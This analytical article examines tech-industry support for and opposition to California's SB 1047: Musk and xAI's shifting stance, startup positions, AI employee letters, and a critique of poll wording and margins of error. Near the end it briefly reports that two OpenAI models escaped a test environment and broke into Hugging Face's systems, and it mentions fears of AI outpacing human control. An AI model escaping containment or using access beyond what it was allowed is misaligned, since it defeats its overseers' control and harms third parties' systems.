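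Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) pointed out that Musk had earlier called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI projects carried on, often with fewer safeguards than those of his rivals. This is a good reason not to assume he will act on what he says, but a weaker reason to doubt his support for SB 1047, since the law would have bound xAI and his call for a pause did not.

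Musk may also have liked the bill because OpenAI opposed it. He had helped to found OpenAI, fallen out with Sam Altman and sued the company twice. But he had supported AI regulation long before he started xAI in 2023. In 2017 he urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before it caused a disaster.

According to Business Insider, Musk called backing the bill a "bitter pill" and pointed out that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". He and Wiener had clashed over a law about schools notifying parents, so he had no obvious wish to do Wiener a favour. But he was connected to the bill's supporters through Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who ran the Center for AI Safety. The center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Musk most likely acted on a long-standing view because someone he trusted asked him to.

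Musk was speaking for himself, and xAI does not appear to have taken a formal position on the bill. Supporters had little reason to press for one, because people generally assumed the company agreed with its owner. Some xAI employees, like some at Anthropic, later signed a letter supporting the bill.

### xAI's later lawsuits

xAI has since become a prominent opponent of state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered the law "modest on its face", since it asks only for high-level summaries of the data.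 In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it temporarily, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported.

The next month xAI sued Colorado over a law requiring companies to prevent discrimination by automated tools, for instance in some employment decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI argued that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to build the state's views into its models. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

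Neither law concerns catastrophic harm, so Musk could consistently oppose both and still favour something like SB 1047. But xAI also complained that regulating AI through a "patchwork" of state laws could hamper innovation and deter competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026). That objection applies to any state AI law, and OpenAI had used it against SB 1047 two years earlier.

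Musk still wants someone to check frontier models before their release, but he no longer wants the state to take the lead. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the leading developers should give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted the government to act only if a company failed to fix a problem that another had flagged. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was safe to release.

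The plan is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it would let competitors see a company's unreleased models, which the bill did not. But it depends on voluntary cooperation between companies whose leaders are often in open conflict. Musk acknowledged that he and Altman would have to set aside their differences.

### Startups and founders

The bill's sponsors named three startups among its supporters: Notion, which makes software for notes and documents; Imbue, which develops AI agents; and Magic, which builds AI models that write code. Their list deserves some caution because they wanted their coalition to look broad. Magic's support at least fits its earlier conduct, since Anthropic had named it in July, alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a company with a voluntary safety policy similar to the protocols that SB 1047 would require.

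Notion, which mostly builds products on other companies' models, backed the bill despite Andreessen Horowitz's warning that a court-ordered shutdown could cut off startups like it.

The bill's sponsors said only that Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had praised it. Their praise shows that opinion in the technology world was divided, but it was not a formal endorsement by a company.

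The sponsors' list of supporters named only three startups, though it was not exhaustive, while more than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter opposing the bill. Most startups took no public side, but those that did seem to have been mostly against the bill.

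## Did people who work in tech support the bill?

Some tech workers supported the bill, including people whose employers were fighting it. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter backing SB 1047. In a poll that July, California voters who worked in tech favoured the bill by 64 percent to 17. But neither the letter nor the poll shows what most staff at the frontier developers thought. The letter represents only the people who signed it, and the poll probably reached about 100 tech workers of all kinds, few of whom can have been involved with frontier models.

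### Letters from AI company employees

The employees published their letter on 9 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They also thought it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier developers to test for such risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. Their view on testing mattered because Meta had complained that no benchmarks existed for the tests.

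Axios put the number of signers at around 120. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard count in which 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The rest had left such companies or worked for companies that had not opposed the bill, such as Anthropic. They included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, also signed, although he would probably have had to help the company comply.

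Google's parent company had about 180,000 employees in 2024 and Meta about 70,000, so the 37 signers were roughly one employee in 7,000. Google DeepMind is a fairer comparison because most of those employees did not work on frontier models. Its 19 signers were still less than 1 percent of its few thousand staff.

These percentages are only a minimum for support. Some employees who liked the bill may never have seen the letter, and others may not have wanted to contradict their employer in public. But the letter probably attracted people who already worried about catastrophic risks. Staff who opposed the bill had less reason to write a letter, because their companies' lobbyists were already arguing against it.

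Employees also had some reason to fear speaking out. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, signed the September letter. In August, they had written in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that the company told them to give up the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in vested equity. OpenAI had dropped this practice in May, after journalists exposed it, but current staff had seen how the company might treat its critics.

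Saunders and Kokotajlo sent their letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 22 August, just after OpenAI came out against the bill. They called themselves "disappointed but not surprised". OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead, but Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that the federal bills it favoured would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. They also dismissed fears that developers would leave California, since the bill would apply to any company doing business there.

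Their most useful claim was that OpenAI had already promised governments most of what SB 1047 required, but had once released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. If that is right, a published protocol and an annual audit would have provided a check that voluntary promises did not. But the two had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI, so their views are a poor guide to those of the employees who stayed.

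Legislators had heard from AI company staff even earlier. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened by quoting a warning from current and former employees of frontier developers about dangers as extreme as human extinction. But those employees were not writing about SB 1047.

### The letter asking for a veto

Opponents of the bill had a longer list of names. By 16 September 2024 the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto had 228 entries, although four people were listed twice. Anyone could sign through an online form. About 80 of the signers were founders or chief executives, and the others included investors, professors, students, software engineers, think-tank staff and two retired people. Six people from one startup, Kindo, accounted for nine of the entries.

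Only five signers listed Meta, Google or OpenAI as their employer. The best known was Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University.

The difference between these five and the 37 who signed the employees' letter does not show that staff at the opposing companies favoured the bill by seven to one. The veto letter's signatories came mainly from startups and universities, and an employee who agreed with Google or Meta could leave the argument to the company. The totals of 228 and 113 are not comparable either, because only people who had worked for AI companies could join the smaller group.

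The *Open Letter* is better evidence about the rest of the technology industry. Many of its signers built products on open models and feared that large companies would stop releasing them. Cole Roberts, who ran a healthcare startup, wrote that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the open-source developer Nous Research, told Newsom that the company had begun moving its offices out of California. These people opposed the bill even though few of them would have had to comply with it themselves.

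Not all of the letter's signers opposed regulation in general. The letter endorsed "thoughtful regulation of AI" that was grounded in evidence and made AI safer. Some signers went further than the letter in comments they added, and one wrote that California needed less regulation of everything, especially technology.

### The July poll

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,000 California voters online on 9 July 2024. The question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that would require safety tests from companies developing advanced AI and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions".

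Respondents then read arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents predicted needless red tape, companies leaving the state, and harm to small and open-source developers. They also accused supporters of "fear mongering".

| Group | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Works in tech | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Does not work in tech | 58% | 20% | 22% |

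The question was fairer than many that advocates commission, because it included the opponents' main objections. But few people will defend a company that failed to take appropriate precautions, so the description of the bill probably helped its supporters. The accusation of fear mongering may also have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had an interest in the result. Its press release, *New Poll*, describes its core mission as showing that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, released the poll on 23 July. In its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), executive director Anthony Aguirre described voters, "including tech workers", as united in support. A group that splits 64 to 17 is not united, so Aguirre made the same mistake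 as the "Silicon Valley" headlines, in the opposite direction.

**The missing sample size.** AIPI gave a margin of error of 5.2 points for the whole sample but did not say how many respondents worked in tech. That number matters because the margin grows as a group gets smaller, in proportion to one over the square root of its size. If a tenth of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech, their margin was:

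5.2 × √(1,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 16 points

On that assumption, support among tech workers could have been anywhere from about 48 to 80 percent.

A reasonable guess is that tech workers made up a tenth of the weighted sample. The AI Policy Institute's detailed tables put support for creating the Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments later removed, at 71 percent among tech workers, 51 percent among everyone else and 53 percent overall. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups, so tech workers' share was about (53 − 51) ÷ (71 − 51), or 10 percent. Because the institute rounded its percentages, the share could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, which gives a margin of error of between 13 and 23 points.

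The 47-point lead is too large to be a fluke of sampling, even with a 16-point margin of error. The poll is therefore decent evidence that more tech workers supported the bill as AIPI described it than opposed it. It does not show that they liked the bill more than other voters did, since the gap between the groups was only 6 points. The margin of error also covers only random error, not any difference between people who join online survey panels and people who don't.

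Only 46 percent of the tech group wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, but 64 percent wanted Newsom to sign it if it passed. Among other voters, support rose only from 47 to 50 percent. Small samples don't explain the tech group's jump, because the same people answered both questions. Most of it came from tech workers who had been unsure how they wanted their legislators to vote. This suggests that many of them had no settled opinion of the bill, which they may have first heard of in the survey.

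The AI Policy Institute also misreported some of its own results in its press release. The release put tech workers' support at 60 percent for holding developers liable and 70 percent for requiring safety tests. The detailed tables show 73 percent for liability, 60 percent for testing and 70 percent for emergency shutdown, so whoever wrote the release seems to have copied numbers from the wrong questions. This was probably carelessness rather than spin, because one error understated support by 13 points and the other overstated it by 10.

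"Works in tech" also covers far more people than the staff of frontier developers. It could include someone who repairs a hospital's computers or sells accounting software. California has more than a million tech workers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had a few thousand employees in 2024. A random sample of 100 tech workers would most likely include nobody from either company, so the poll cannot show whether the 113 signers of the September letter were typical of their colleagues.

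### How the wording changed the result

In other pollsters' surveys that summer, support for the bill among all voters ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Most of that spread probably came from differences in the questions.

The lowest figure for support came from a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted before the final votes. Its pollster, Rosenblatt (2024), reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. His firm had first told them that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and that small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". The question included no mention of catastrophic harm and no argument for the bill. In the previous question, the firm had told voters that AI could create up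 to 11 million jobs in California within five years, though the state has only about 18 million jobs.

Lovely (2024), in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, published the wording of the Chamber's survey and called it a push poll. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to as many voters as possible. The Chamber's was a real survey with a slanted question, but that distinction doesn't make its headline number more useful.

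Polls for the bill's sponsors found the highest support. In a YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project (2024), a co-sponsor, 78 percent of 1,136 voters nationwide supported the bill. YouGov told them that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid. The question included no opposing argument. The *California Likely Voter Survey*, a poll for the Center for AI Safety, used almost the same description and found 77 percent support.

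Critics had also complained about the AI Policy Institute's polls, so in September the institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The question in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* mentioned the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It also included the opponents' argument that harming open-source AI would concentrate power in a few companies. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The institute had found almost the same split, 65 to 25, with its own wording in early August.

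The September poll is the best evidence of what California voters thought, because an opponent of the bill helped write the questions. Supporters' lead shrank as voters heard more. When the AI Policy Institute gave fuller arguments from each side, 54 percent agreed with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When it named prominent people and groups in each camp, the split was 48 to 33. The institute's summary gives no separate figures for tech workers, so the poll cannot confirm the July result for them.

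### Later letters from AI company staff

AI company employees have since signed letters on other issues with many more signatures. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number later reached almost 1,000 (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). These employees wanted their companies to resist government pressure, whereas the 2024 signers had wanted a government to regulate their companies.

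A statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is closer to the subject of SB 1047. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers feared that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to slow this process.

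The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not endorse any particular law, so they were asking much less of their employers than SB 1047 would have.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an online copy of the list, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The last three companies, which had opposed SB 1047, accounted for 583 signers, compared with the 37 people from opposing companies who signed in 2024. The 583 included Dean Ball, who had since joined OpenAI.

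The increase does not show that hundreds of employees at these companies had silently supported SB 1047, because the companies had since grown and the technology had become more alarming. Days before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Signing was also easier in 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so about three-quarters of the signers were agreeing with their employers. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter, signed anonymously.
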